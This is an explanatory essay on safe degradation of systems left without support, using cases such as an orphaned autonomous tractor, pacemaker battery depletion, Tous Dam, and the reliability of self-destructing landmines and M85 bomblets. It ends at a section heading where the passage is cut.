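# Designing AI systems to degrade safely over decades of unsupported deployment

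## What happens to a system when nobody looks after it

A system is in unsupported deployment when it still operates but nobody updates it, monitors it or is responsible for it. This happens easily to autonomous machines because the hardware often outlasts the company that sold it. The design problem is to make such machines degrade safely, so that they lose their functions through age or neglect in an order that reduces the danger to people. Engineers have faced this problem in landmines, satellites and heart implants, and now face it in vehicles and software built on machine learning.

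One example of a system left without its maker is the Monarch MK-V, a "driver-optional" electric tractor that weighs about 2.6 tonnes and has a pod of cameras on its roof. In April 2026 its maker, Monarch Tractor of California, closed its headquarters, laid off its employees and sold its technology to the construction-equipment company Caterpillar. According to *MK V Tractor*, a page on the repair-guide site iFixit, Caterpillar has announced no support for existing owners. Tractors in varying states of repair sell at auction, and a group on the code-sharing site GitHub works on keeping them running. One owner, the organic winegrower Patrick O'Connor, complained that the tractors too often veered off straight paths and damaged his vines. According to the Miami Herald's *This startup was supposed to revolutionize California's wine industry*, he still uses his, but only as a battery and to cut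 wood.

### Three kinds of ageing

"Ageing" covers wear, changes in the environment, and loss of support, which are largely independent processes. For example, a robot mower's tilt sensor may corrode while the lawn stays the same and the maker still supports the product. The mower may also be as good as new, with its maker still in business, when the family digs a pond where its map shows grass. If the maker goes bankrupt while the mower and lawn are unchanged, the mower will cut exactly as it did the day before, but nobody will replace a corroded sensor or update the map to show a new pond.

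Wear is the most familiar of the three. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls it physical ageing in its nuclear safety glossary and gives corrosion, embrittlement and fouling as examples. The agency deliberately keeps the definition neutral, since changes that come with age may not affect safety or may even improve it. Which part fails first matters more than how fast the parts fail. A mower with a dead battery is harmless, but one with a dead tilt sensor and a working blade motor is more dangerous than a new one.

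A machine in perfect condition can still end up outside its operating limits, the conditions of place, time, weather, users and inputs for which its makers designed and tested it. In a plenary talk, *Software Aging*, the computer scientist David Parnas (1994) described how this happens to software. He said that a program he built in 1960 would still do its job perfectly if he could find a Bendix computer to run it on, but nobody would use it. Parnas argued that software products age in use. He accepted that software is mathematics, that mathematics does not decay, and that a program found wrong in a hundred years must therefore have been wrong from the start, but he thought this was irrelevant to how products age.

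He worried mostly about losing customers as their expectations rose. When a machine can hurt people, changes in its surroundings matter more than changes in what users want. *Invisible Bridges* (Madhavan, 2025), an essay on the ends of AI systems, gives an example closer to safety: decades-old bank programs written in COBOL still carry core workloads but protect less and less against sophisticated threats.

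Loss of support deprives a system of the staff who would fix faults, its servers, its spare parts, and the knowledge of why it was built as it was. Madhavan recalls that much of NASA's Apollo know-how was in engineers' heads and was lost when they retired. The IAEA groups missing spare parts and outdated procedures with obsolescence as "non-physical ageing". For machines without an owner, it is useful to distinguish loss of support from changes in the world around the machine, because those changes call for a redesign or a withdrawal, and without support nobody is there to carry out either.

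Outsiders sometimes take over maintenance. In The Western Producer's *Monarch electric tractor's future in Canada unclear as Caterpillar takes over*, Chuck Baresich, a representative of Haggerty AgRobotics, Monarch's Canadian distributor, said Haggerty would run its own software on the tractors if the Monarch server went down. The danger is what Parnas called "ignorant surgery". People who change a program without understanding its original design almost always damage its structure, and after enough such changes nobody understands it, including the designers. He also mentioned early cases in which each correction introduced more than one new error on average. Haggerty is better placed than most outsiders because it had already serviced the tractors and modified some of their software, which a buyer at an auction would not have done.

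### Safe states and how a machine reaches them

A safe state is the condition in which a system does least harm if left there. A lift stopped at a floor with its doors open is in a safe state, but a lift stuck between floors is not, even though its motor is off in both cases. For a nuclear reactor, the IAEA requires that the chain reaction has stopped and that the fundamental safety functions, including cooling, can continue stably for a long time. It also recognises a lesser "controlled state", which has to last only until staff can bring the plant to a safe one. The distinction matters for unsupported machines because a controlled state is not enough if nobody is coming. A car that has stopped in a traffic lane with its hazard lights on, for example, is in a controlled state at best.

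An active mechanism has to work before the system becomes safe. If the timer that switches off an oven jams, for example, the oven stays hot. A passive mechanism makes the system safe when something runs out or breaks, as a candle goes out when the wax is gone. The IAEA makes a similar distinction between components, classing pumps and relays as active because they depend on power, movement or a signal from outside, and pipes and vessels as passive. It says a few parts, such as check valves, need special consideration before they are assigned to either class. Safeguards can be just as hard to classify, since a battery that runs flat is a passive mechanism only until somebody connects a solar panel that keeps it charged.

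Passive safeguards are attractive for a system that will go decades without maintenance. As the IAEA points out, a failure in a backup system may not show until the backup is needed. Power station staff find such failures by testing, but nobody tests an abandoned machine, so its shutdown timer could stop working fifteen years before it is due to act.

Adding safeguards helps only if they fail separately. Two alarm clocks plugged into the same socket will both stop in a power cut. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw disables several safeguards, or many units, at once. Software is especially prone to it because every copy contains the same mistakes.

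A lease is a permission to operate that, like paid parking, lapses unless someone renews it. A machine under a lease stops when its maker stops renewing it, even if nobody has noticed that the maker is gone. The machine needs a trustworthy clock and a check that still works, so the lease is an active mechanism unless something physical enforces it. When the lease lapses, the machine stops for everyone, including people who still rely on it. A product that cannot run without its maker's server is already under a lease in practice, even if nobody meant the arrangement as a safeguard.

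### Stopping, doing less, or carrying on

When support ends, a machine can stop, continue with fewer powers, or continue unchanged.

Moxie, an AI-powered robot companion for children, is one of the machines that stop working without support. When its maker, Embodied, shut down in December 2024, the company told customers to expect every robot to stop working, likely within days, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). Parents lost several hundred dollars and had to explain the loss to their children, but a robot that stops working this way doesn't injure anyone.

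Neato's robot vacuum cleaners still work without their cloud service, but with fewer functions. When Neato Robotics closed in 2023, its parent company, the German group Vorwerk, promised in writing to run the service for another five years. Heise online's *Vorwerk shuts down Neato cloud* reported that it ended the service in October 2025, about three years early. The company said that security standards and regulation had changed and that it could no longer maintain the old infrastructure reliably. Owners lost app control, cleaning schedules and mapping. Neato Robotics' *Announcement* (2025) explained that they can still press a button once to make the robot clean the whole house. This is a fairly good example of safe degradation, because the remote functions stopped working and the remaining one needs a person standing next to the machine.

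A landmine with no deactivation mechanism is the clearest example of a device that keeps operating unchanged. It never had any support, and the end of the war does not change how its fuze works.

Madhavan classifies the ends of AI systems differently, as abrupt termination, gradual obsolescence, or an influence that lingers after the system is gone. He borrows the designer Joe Macleod's word "endineering" for designing products with their closure in mind. He wants knowledge to survive and users not to be stranded, which is reasonable for a medical research tool but close to the opposite of what one wants from a mine.

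### Why "off" is safe for a mine and not for a flood gate

When a mine stops working, the danger it creates goes away, except for any that remains in its explosive. But a pacemaker protects against a slow heartbeat and a flood gate protects against a river, dangers that exist without the device, so switching either one off exposes people to them.

Tous Dam, in the Spanish province of Valencia, released floodwater through three gates, each about 15 metres wide and 11 metres tall, that needed electric power to open. In 1982 a storm brought some 560 millimetres of rain in 24 hours, about a normal year's worth. *Tous Dam (Spain, 1982)* reports that the electricity grid failed early in the storm, and that the only working generator on the site was under water before the engineer arrived at nine in the morning. Flooding blocked the road, so a replacement didn't arrive until around two in the afternoon,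 too late to help. Shortly after seven that evening, water flowed over the top of the dam and eroded its middle. Eight people died and roughly 100,000 had to evacuate.

One storm had taken out the main power, the backup and the route help would have taken, a clear example of common-cause failure. But the dam might have failed even with power, because it could pass only about 7,100 cubic metres of water a second with all three gates open, and inflow may have peaked near 9,900. The case study attributes much of the disaster to that shortfall. When engineers rebuilt the dam in 1996, they raised its height and gave it an open spillway with no gates, large enough for the biggest flood they considered possible there. This safeguard is passive, since water that rises high enough flows out without anyone having to power or open a gate.

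### Two opposite errors

A system may keep running when it should stop, or stop while people depend on it. Two patients with old pacemakers provide an example of each error.

*Adverse clinical events caused by pacemaker battery depletion* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) describes how a pacemaker loses functions in stages as its battery runs down. In the first stage, which usually lasts three to six months, it saves power by turning off the feature that adjusts the heart rate to activity and by changing its pacing mode and rate. If nobody replaces it, it gradually stops working. This is safe degradation by design, because functions that provide comfort are lost before those that maintain the heartbeat, but it depends on a doctor checking the device within those months.

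*Pacing cessation just before generator replacement* (Mitsumizo, Takahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a 77-year-old man in Japan who had carried his pacemaker for 16 years and had missed all follow-up for the last two. The device was designed to settle at a safety rate of about 67.5 beats a minute as its battery ran down. Doctors measured 24, then 14 the next day, and the pacing stopped altogether in the operating room, minutes before they replaced the device. His own heart supplied about 40 beats a minute, which kept him stable. The manufacturer had no definitive explanation, but its technical comments suggest that the weakening battery took longer and longer to charge the capacitor behind each pulse. The pacemaker had passed the last stage of its designed fallback, and its behaviour then depended on the failing battery.

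A device that has been switched off can start working again when its battery runs down. *Device–device interference triggered by an abandoned pacemaker* (Wang, Mueller-Leisse and colleagues, 2024) describes a 79-year-old man in Germany whose doctors had switched off his old abdominal pacemaker and given him a new one inside the heart. They left the old one in place because he did not want another operation. When its battery ran down, the old pacemaker entered its end-of-life mode and began pacing again. The new pacemaker registered these pulses as natural heartbeats and did not send its own, but the pulses were often too weak to make the heart contract. His heart rate fell to 30 beats per minute. The doctors could not reprogram the old pacemaker in this mode, so they set the new one to pace regardless of what it sensed, and later removed the old one.

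These are single cases, and Wang and colleagues note that two such devices in one body are rare. But the pacemaker reactivated by design. Near the end of its battery life, a pacemaker of this kind switches to a preset mode whatever its previous setting, including "off". For safety, the backup mode that follows an electrical reset is also active. Pacing when in doubt is the right rule for someone who has no other pacemaker, but it endangered this patient. Making one of the two errors rarer usually makes the other more common, and a designer has to choose the balance in advance for people and circumstances that nobody can foresee. This is especially hard with machines that are dangerous both running and stopped, such as a car on a motorway.

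### What a learned system adds

The pacemaker's engineers had written down a number for the end of its life, so the doctors could tell that 14 was wrong. Machine learning systems often have no such number. Developers train these systems to fit a large set of examples rather than writing their rules. Nobody has specified what should happen for inputs unlike those examples, but the system produces an output anyway. An image classifier with ten labels will typically assign one of them to a picture of an eleventh thing, sometimes with high confidence. A chatbot can describe a repealed law in the same tone as a current one. Conventional software also misbehaves outside its limits, but quite often it does so visibly, with an error or a crash, and there may be a specification to judge it against. A learned system can keep producing plausible outputs after the data it receives have drifted from the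 data it was trained on, a difference that researchers call distribution shift.

Monarch's history suggests that an autonomous machine can have very narrow operating limits. Its co-founder Praveen Penmetsa defended the technology in AgFunderNews' *Monarch Tractor CEO—'We should have pivoted harder and faster'*, citing more than 500 machines in the field, over 130,000 hours of customer use and success in pushing feed on dairy farms. But he conceded that different farms turned out to be different "operating domains", each of which took a huge effort to automate. The Western Producer, citing the distributor, reports that the tractors needed an indoor positioning system to work autonomously inside barns, and that Monarch had not developed one. None of these accounts establishes why O'Connor's tractor left its row. All of the trouble began while the company still existed, so it is not evidence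 of ageing.

Since the closure, no engineer has been available to adapt a tractor when it moves to a new site. A tractor set up for one vineyard can be sold at auction to a farm with different slopes, different rows and perhaps a barn. It can then be operating outside its limits even though no part has worn out and neither farm has changed. The new owner can't count on the driving software to detect this, because its judgement of unfamiliar ground may be unreliable. A dependable way of stopping the tractor has to rely on something simpler than the learned software, such as a fence, a lease or a battery.

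## Landmines that switch themselves off

Governments agreed more than a century ago that some weapons should not stay dangerous once their owner has lost control of them. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 forbade countries to lay unanchored automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship's hull touches them, unless the mines became harmless within an hour of leaving the layer's control. Anchored contact mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose. A designer can meet that second rule with a passive mechanism, such as a switch that stays closed only while the mooring cable pulls on it.

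The convention was weaker than these rules suggest. Countries whose mines did not yet meet the standard promised only to convert them "as soon as possible", and the rules applied only in wars where every country fighting had joined. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the treaty's history, concludes that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since, though it did influence customary law. The convention also effectively leaves out modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism or noise without touching it.

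### The limits of 1996

*Amended Protocol II* (1996), part of a United Nations convention on conventional weapons, sets numerical limits for landmines. The limits apply mainly to remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, which aircraft, artillery or rockets scatter from a distance. At most 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that disables it when an essential component, such as the battery, runs out. With both mechanisms, at most one activated mine in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

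Under the two limits, 100 of every 1,000 activated mines may still be active after 30 days, but only one after 120 days, so the backup has to disable 99 of those 100.

The 0.01 is the backup's failure rate among mines whose self-destruct mechanism has already failed. A manufacturer who measures the backup's failure rate in ordinary mines and multiplies it by the self-destruct mechanism's failure rate assumes that the failures are independent, which they may not be. If a mine's clock circuit is dead from the start, the mine does not explode on time, and its battery may also last longer than the designer intended because the circuit draws no current.

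The protocol contains one rule about the order in which a mine's parts stop working. Some mines have an anti-handling device, which sets the mine off when somebody tampers with it. The protocol prohibits self-deactivating mines whose anti-handling device can keep working after the rest of the mine has stopped. Without this rule, a mine that no longer reacted to footsteps could still kill anyone trying to remove it.

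The numerical limits do not apply to many mines. A mine that breaks on landing and never arms does not count, because the percentages refer to activated mines. The protocol does not cover anti-ship mines. Remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines need a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism and a backup only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol sets no failure rate for them. Countries could also delay compliance for up to nine years for mines they had already produced.

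The protocol allows an army to lay anti-personnel mines by hand without a built-in mechanism if it puts them inside a fenced and marked area, keeps soldiers there to watch it, and clears the mines before leaving. Human support then takes the place of a safeguard in the device. But the protocol excuses the army from these duties if enemy action forces it out and makes compliance impossible. The mines then stay active and unguarded, which is when a built-in mechanism would have been most useful.

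### Timers and batteries

In July 2002, governments met in Geneva to discuss stricter rules for anti-vehicle mines. *Information on Technical Measures Related to AV Mines* (2002), a US working paper for the meeting, compares three ways a mine can disable itself to household objects. Self-destruction is like an alarm clock, because the mine blows up at a set time. Self-neutralisation is like a microwave oven, because a timer makes the fuze or another part unworkable without an explosion. Self-deactivation is like a flashlight, because the mine stops working when its battery is flat.

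An explosion removes the mine, so clearance teams only have to confirm that nothing is left. Self-neutralisation avoids the danger of the explosion and lets an army collect the mines and fit new fuzes. But the mines stay where they are, and clearance teams may still have to treat them as dangerous.

The paper's main argument is that self-deactivation "always works" because the mine is safe if the battery or another component needed for self-deactivation fails. Self-destruction and self-neutralisation are active mechanisms, so the mine remains lethal if the timer breaks.

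This is true only of mines that need a battery to fire. A mine whose pressure plate releases a mechanical striker has no battery to run out. Even in an electrical mine, the battery doesn't run out on an exact date, and a passerby can't see that it is flat. The United States did not propose relying on batteries alone, because mines would then stay active for up to 120 days instead of 30, and commanders would not know exactly when their own troops could cross.

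The US Army's scatterable mines combine a timer and a battery. *Military Operations* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, describes their life cycle based on the Army's 1998 field manual. A mine must receive two arming signals at launch, usually a physical one such as spin and an electronic one that also sets the self-destruct time. It waits long enough to come to rest, then tests its circuits. About 0.5% of mines fail this test and explode immediately, which is safer than leaving them on the ground with faulty circuits. The others stay active for a set period, usually 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and explode when 80 to 100% of it has passed, so a four-hour mine can explode after three hours and twelve minutes.

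### Counting danger in mine-years

The United States proposed measuring the risk that landmines pose to civilians in mine-years, where one mine-year is one active mine for one year. It argued that the number of mines an army uses is a poor measure because the danger grows with the time each mine stays active.

Take 1,000 mines over 30 years. If they have no mechanisms and all stay active, they add up to 30,000 mine-years. If they only just meet the protocol's limits, and every mine stays active until the last permitted day, the sum looks like this:

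| Period | Active mines | Mine-years |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 days | 1,000 | 82 |
| Day 30 to day 120 | 100 | 25 |
| Day 120 to year 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | | about 137 |

The reduction is about 99.5%, so an army would have to lay roughly 220 times as many mines to cancel the benefit. The working paper gives 99.6% without showing its calculation, but the method used here produces that figure for mines that would otherwise last about 35 years.

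The result depends heavily on the few mines that stay active after day 120. Each additional one per thousand adds almost 30 mine-years, so having 20 per thousand instead of one would raise the total from 137 to about 700. That is still a reduction of almost 98%, so the case for the mechanisms holds even without the very high reliability that their supporters claim.

Counting mine-years also treats all times and places as equally dangerous. A mine on a battlefield that civilians have fled counts the same as one in a field a family has returned to plough. In Syria, where many people returned after the government fell at the end of 2024, casualties from mines and unexploded ordnance rose by more than 50% in 2025, to 1,602, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). If later years are more dangerous, the count understates the value of a working mechanism.

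### How much the tests can prove

By 2002 the United States had tested 35,093 anti-personnel and 31,165 anti-vehicle mines with self-destruct mechanisms on a proving ground. It reported that none were still live after 15 days.

The true failure rate could be above zero even though there were no failures in 66,258 trials. If each mine has a probability *p* of staying live, the chance of finding no live mine in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Here, that is 3/66,258, or about 1 in 22,000. If the true rate were higher, zero failures would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

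This is good evidence that the mines can fail less often than the protocol's limit of one in 1,000, at least on ground like the proving ground. It does not establish the paper's claim that the self-destruct mechanism is 99.9999% reliable. Showing a failure rate below one in a million by testing alone would take about three million trials without a failure. The Department of Defense's 2020 *Landmine Policy* put the chance that a US mine remains active after its set period at 6 in a million, which would take about 500,000 such trials to show. Engineers can calculate rates this low by multiplying the failure rates of separate mechanisms, but the result is valid only if the failures are independent.

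Reliability also depends on the ground. GAO found that the US military services' own field manuals warned of lower reliability on sand, snow, hillsides, vegetation and hard surfaces, although the United States said that its tests covered the full range of conditions. Mines can break apart on concrete, and some types may not arm on uneven ground.

Test records from after the 1991 Gulf War also contain failures. An Army study from 2000 reported dud rates of over 7% and over 10% for two versions of the Remote Anti-Armor Mine (RAAM), an anti-tank mine that artillery fires. In a test of the Volcano system, which scatters mines from a dispenser, 66 of 564 mines failed. Most of these failures did not leave a live mine behind. At least 24 had never armed, for example, and six exploded early. But one was a hazardous dud, meaning it could still explode. One hazardous dud in 564 mines is hard to reconcile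 with none in 66,258, unless the testers were counting different things.

### The mines left in Kuwait

The Gulf War was the largest combat use of these mines by US forces. The Defense Department told GAO that the services had used 117,634 self-destructing mines and that the self-destruct mechanism failed 0.01% of the time. GAO calculated that this rate should have left about 12 duds. Conventional Munitions Systems, a US company, reported finding 1,977 duds in the one sector of the battlefield, out of seven, that the Kuwaiti government paid it to clear.

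The Department of Defense called the company's data unreliable. It said the company had misidentified ordnance and confused the names of mine systems, and that GAO was mixing up landmines with other unexploded ordnance. Its best example was the RAAM, of which the company reported 746 duds although US forces had fired only 432. The department also pointed to the company's claim that somebody had used mines to attack an aircraft, which armies don't use landmines to do.

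GAO could not resolve the RAAM count. But even without the RAAMs, 1,231 duds remain, about a hundred times as many as the claimed rate predicts. Most of these were Gator mines, which aircraft drop in cluster bombs. The company found 1,046 of them in its sector, or 0.9% of all the Gator mines the services reported using anywhere. GAO also noted that the department had offered no alternative data, and that one of the department's own studies had relied on the company's figures. The department's project manager for mines had visited the clearance operation and judged its records thorough and accurate.

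The total number of mines is also uncertain. Two months before GAO published its figure of 117,634, the United States had put the total at 165,030 in its working paper, a difference of more than 47,000. One explanation Defense Department experts suggested for the duds was that US forces had used many thousands more mines than they reported. This is plausible, because an Army report said the Air Force had flown more than 35 Gator missions without recording them. But the claimed failure rate would still be too low, since it implies only about 17 duds even for the larger total.

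The two sides disagree mainly about whether the mines left on the ground had activated, and less than it first seems about how many there were. The working paper itself says that clearance teams found and destroyed 1% of the mines, which would be about 1,650. It says that these mines had broken and never activated, that an unactivated mine is harmless, and that no mine worked after its self-destruct time.

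Former employees of the clearance company told GAO that the mines had failed to self-destruct and could have been hazardous. Some thought they had seen Gator duds explode with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war, and suspected the desert heat. If they were right, those mines were still dangerous after their batteries ran down. But their accounts rely on memory and guesswork, and neither side said how many of the 1,977 mines had armed.

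The Army's manual supports the company's figures better than the department's. It says that no mines should remain after the self-destruct time, but also that 2 to 5% fail to self-destruct as intended. For 117,634 mines, that is about 2,400 to 5,900 failures, so 1,977 duds in one sector are not surprising.

Such a rate would still have met the protocol's 30-day limit, which allows 10% of activated mines to fail to self-destruct. It is unclear whether the mines also met the 120-day limit of one working mine in 1,000, which would have allowed about 118 across the whole theatre of war. If more than about 6% of the mines in the company's sector still worked after 120 days, the total was over that limit. The protocol did not exist in 1991, but the example shows that a count of duds is little help in judging compliance.

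The services attributed no US casualties to US mines. GAO pointed out that records of explosions were too vague to rule out such casualties, and the Department of Defense replied that there was no evidence of any. Clearing a mine that is almost certainly dead takes disposal teams nearly as long as clearing a live one, because they can't be sure it is dead. They were supposed to wait 22 days before approaching Gator duds, the longest self-destruct period plus a 50 percent margin, and then normally to blow them up from a distance.

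### Regulating the mechanism or banning the mine

The protocol permits anti-personnel mines and regulates how long they last, whereas the 1997 Ottawa Convention, or Mine Ban Treaty, prohibits them. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), members promise never to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, to destroy their stocks within four years and to clear their mined land within ten. The legal website Just Security notes that the ban includes self-destructing mines because they endanger civilians. The treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines, so a hand-laid one with no timer can be legal under both agreements.

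Supporters of regulation argue that armies need mines to slow or redirect an enemy that outnumbers them. The Department of Defense wrote in 2020 that giving up mines would put American soldiers at risk, and that self-destruct and self-deactivation features prevent mines from threatening civilians after a war. On this view, the harm comes from mines that stay active for decades, and engineers can prevent it without losing the military benefit.

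Supporters of the ban reply that the mechanism does not change what the mine does while it is active. Amnesty International USA calls self-destructing mines "equally indiscriminate", because the victim still sets them off. The mine-year table gives this objection some weight. More than half of the 137 mine-years fall in the first 30 days, before the protocol requires any mechanism to have acted, and a timer does not protect a child who steps on a mine on the tenth day. But the objection does not count against the other part of the American case, that a mine that stops working within months is much less dangerous over 30 years than one that doesn't.

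The ban has produced results. Global Rift, citing the annual Landmine Monitor report, says that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines and that 32 members have cleared all the minefields they knew of. Destroying a mine removes the risk that its self-destruct mechanism will fail, so these results do not depend on reliability figures.

The treaty's weakness is that countries can stay out or leave. The United States, Russia and China never joined. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December 2025. Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five cited the threat from Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Finland, Lithuania and Poland also planned to start producing mines. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, but the other members say the treaty does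 not allow suspension. A country may withdraw with six months' notice, but not while it is at war. After these departures and the addition of three new members, 162 countries remain bound.

US policy has moved back towards regulating mines by their mechanisms. A memo of 2 December 2025 from the Department of War (2025), as the Defense Department now calls itself, replaced the Biden administration's stricter rules. It removed geographic limits on the use of mines and let regional commanders authorise them. It kept the ban on using mines without self-destruct and self-deactivation features. It goes further than the protocol in one respect, by requiring every activated mine, including those that soldiers lay by hand, to be designed to self-destruct within 30 days and to have a backup. The memo also orders regular reliability checks of both mechanisms in stored mines. This interim policy applies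 until the secretary signs a new one, and the memo asked officials to recommend a replacement within 90 days.

The US Army's Volcano dispenser can spread up to 960 mines over 32 acres (about 13 hectares), and *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the Army is testing an autonomous version. If its mines only just met the protocol's reliability standard for anti-personnel mines, a full load would leave about one working mine after 120 days.

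Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports at least 1,955 deaths. About 84% of the casualties were civilians, according to ABC News, and Myanmar alone had 1,891. These totals are not enough to decide between the two policies, because they combine mines with other explosives and do not show how many mines had a timer.

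A government that leaves the Ottawa Convention can lay mines that will still be active in 30 years, and its earlier restraint doesn't make them any safer. A mine with a timer and a battery keeps its safeguards even if the government changes its policy, loses the war or loses its minefield maps. But those safeguards are fixed at the factory, so if a whole batch has the same faulty clock, nobody can repair it once the mines are in the ground.

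## Unexploded ordnance and what field records show

Nobody could settle the dispute over the mines in Kuwait, because nobody had counted, for the same area, how many mines had landed, how many had failed and how many of the failures were armed. Researchers later came much closer to such a count for the M85, a bomblet that artillery shells scatter over a target. Like the American mines, it has a self-destruct device meant to stop it from killing people after the fighting. A bomblet that fails to explode is called a dud, and duds are one form of unexploded ordnance, the general term for munitions that were fired or dropped but did not go off.

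Israel Military Industries designed the M85 because older American bomblets, the M42, M46 and M77, failed so often. By 2002 the company had made more than 60 million, according to Human Rights Watch's *Israel and Cluster Munitions*, and many military experts ranked the M85 among the most reliable bomblets. Manufacturers and governments commonly claimed that fewer than 1% failed.

### How the M85 arms itself

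An M85 bomblet weighs 292 grams and looks a little like a large battery. A 155-millimetre shell carries 49 of them. A time fuze opens the shell 400 to 600 metres above the ground, and a small charge pushes the bomblets out of the back. They are still spinning from the shell's passage through the gun barrel, and the spin throws a locking pin in each fuze outwards. A ribbon unfurls from each bomblet, and its drag unscrews the striker, a pointed rod whose tip has been holding a small slide in place. The slide can now move sideways and carry the detonator into line beneath the striker, which arms the bomblet. When the bomblet hits the ground, the striker falls onto the detonator.

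The backup starts before impact, when the slide moves across and a pin strikes a small charge that lights a slow-burning powder. If the striker has not already set off the detonator, the powder should do so 15 seconds after it is lit, normally five to seven seconds after impact.

The backup fuze is an active mechanism that depends on the primary fuze. The powder doesn't light unless the slide moves, so a bomblet that never arms has no working backup. Both fuzes also use the same detonator, so a faulty detonator disables both. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) identifies at least 20 things that can go wrong before either fuze is ready to work.

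They also found a common kind of damage that disables both fuzes at once. Inside the shell, each bomblet's fuze sits in the hollow base of the next bomblet. When the spin throws a stack outwards, one bomblet can lever against its neighbour and crush the slot in which the slide moves. The slide then jams and the bomblet becomes a dud, even if its powder and detonator are good. Testing either fuze on a workbench would miss this common-cause failure.

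### Counting duds in southern Lebanon

Israel fired M85s into southern Lebanon during its 34-day war with Hezbollah in 2006, along with many more of the older American bomblets. The Israeli army did not release records of where it fired them or how many it used, so King, a former British bomb disposal officer, and his two Norwegian co-authors had to work out the numbers from what was on the ground.

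A clearance team specially trained for the study searched the surface and top 20 centimetres of soil at the strike sites and recorded the position and condition of each dud. To estimate how many bomblets had fallen, the researchers looked for empty shell casings, their craters, and the base sections that drop off the shells when they open. Each shell held 49 bomblets. The researchers identified 19 M85 sites, studied six in detail, and found enough evidence at three of them to calculate a failure rate.

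| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East of Aytarun | 4 at most | 196 | at least 19 | at least 9.6% |
| South-east of Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The first site probably had only three shells, which would raise its failure rate to about 13%. One of the 19 duds there had already exploded and killed a goat. At Bafliyah the researchers left out 43 duds from three other shells that had hit the ground unopened or opened too low, because these did not show how reliable the bomblet was. With those duds included, the failure rate at Bafliyah was 25%, which is the relevant rate for a farmer, who has to deal with every dud.

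The sample is biased because clearance organisations report places where they find duds, so a shell whose bomblets all exploded would probably never have entered the study. This bias cannot explain the failure rate at the three sites, where 42 of 392 bomblets (10.7%) were duds. If each bomblet had an independent 1% chance of failing, about 39% of shells would leave at least one dud, and the average failure rate among those shells would be only about 2.6%.

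Eight shells are too few to establish an average failure rate for the whole war, and King and colleagues did not claim to have found one. At a fourth site, the clearance charity Mines Advisory Group estimated a failure rate of 1.5 to 3% after a brief visit, but it expected a full search to find more duds. At another site, the researchers knew of about 20 duds in a square 50 metres across. At a failure rate of 1%, Israeli gunners would have had to land about 40 shells on that square, which would have left obvious traces.

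An earlier warning had come from Iraq, where British forces fired 102,802 M85s in 2003. Their commanders assumed that 0.74% would fail. Knut Furunes, a Norwegian military disposal expert who surveyed the area, remembered finding two to four duds per shell, or 4 to 8%. Nobody kept systematic records of the clearance, so this rate relies on his memory.

### What the tests left untried

Norway owned M85s too, and in 2006 it fired 192 shells at Hjerkinn, a test range where sensors record the time and position of every explosion. Of 9,408 bomblets, 104 failed, a rate of 1.11%. The rate was 1.47% for shells fired with a larger propellant charge and 0.92% for those fired with a smaller one, apparently because a larger charge makes the shells spin faster, which damages the fuzes.

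The backup was rarely needed in this test because Hjerkinn is a flat field of sand and gravel, hard enough to set off nearly every impact fuze. Of the 104 duds, 95 had never armed, so their backups could not act. The backup exploded 26 bomblets that the impact fuze had missed and failed in nine others. The trial used more than 9,000 bomblets but tested only 35 backups, of which 74% worked. With so few cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 60% to over 85%. British defence officials quoted by Human Rights Watch said the manufacturer's own trials had put it at 97%.

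King and colleagues point out that many more impact fuzes would fail on mud, snow or thick vegetation, and the result would then depend on a backup that hardly anyone had tested. This explains why the trial could not reveal a weak backup, but it does not fully explain what happened in Lebanon, where the ground was mostly stony and hard.

In Lebanon, about half of the duds from shells that had opened normally were armed, so both fuzes had failed in roughly 5% of all bomblets, compared with about 0.1% in Norway. If the backup fuzes in Lebanon worked three times in four, as the Norwegian ones did, the impact fuze must have failed in about a fifth of the bomblets, which is hard to believe on stony ground. A shared fault such as a bad detonator seems more likely. King and colleagues suspected such a fault in duds that had armed and landed well on hard, level ground but had not exploded. The Israeli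 bomblets were about 16 years old, roughly twice the age of the Norwegian ones. The researchers doubted that this mattered much, but noted that powder delays age faster than other parts. They did not know which propellant charge the Israeli gunners had used.

Failure rates varied even between tests. British acceptance trials produced 22 failures among 2,940 bomblets, the source of the commanders' 0.74% figure. In 2005 the British fired another 8,575 at Hjerkinn, and 197 failed, or 2.3%. The Ministry of Defence then combined the two sets and reported a rate of 1.9%. *The Humanitarian Impact of Cluster Munitions* (2008), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes a similar pattern for cluster munitions in general. It contrasts claimed failure rates of a few percent, often from tests in ideal conditions, with much higher rates after use in war.

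More realistic tests are possible but expensive. Testers would have to find and remove live duds from deep snow or dense undergrowth, and no programme could cover every combination of slope, soil, weather and crew fatigue. During the 2006 trial, Norway stopped firing for a day because the noise of strong wind made the explosions hard to record. The wind might well have affected the bomblets too.

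### Whether an unarmed dud is safe

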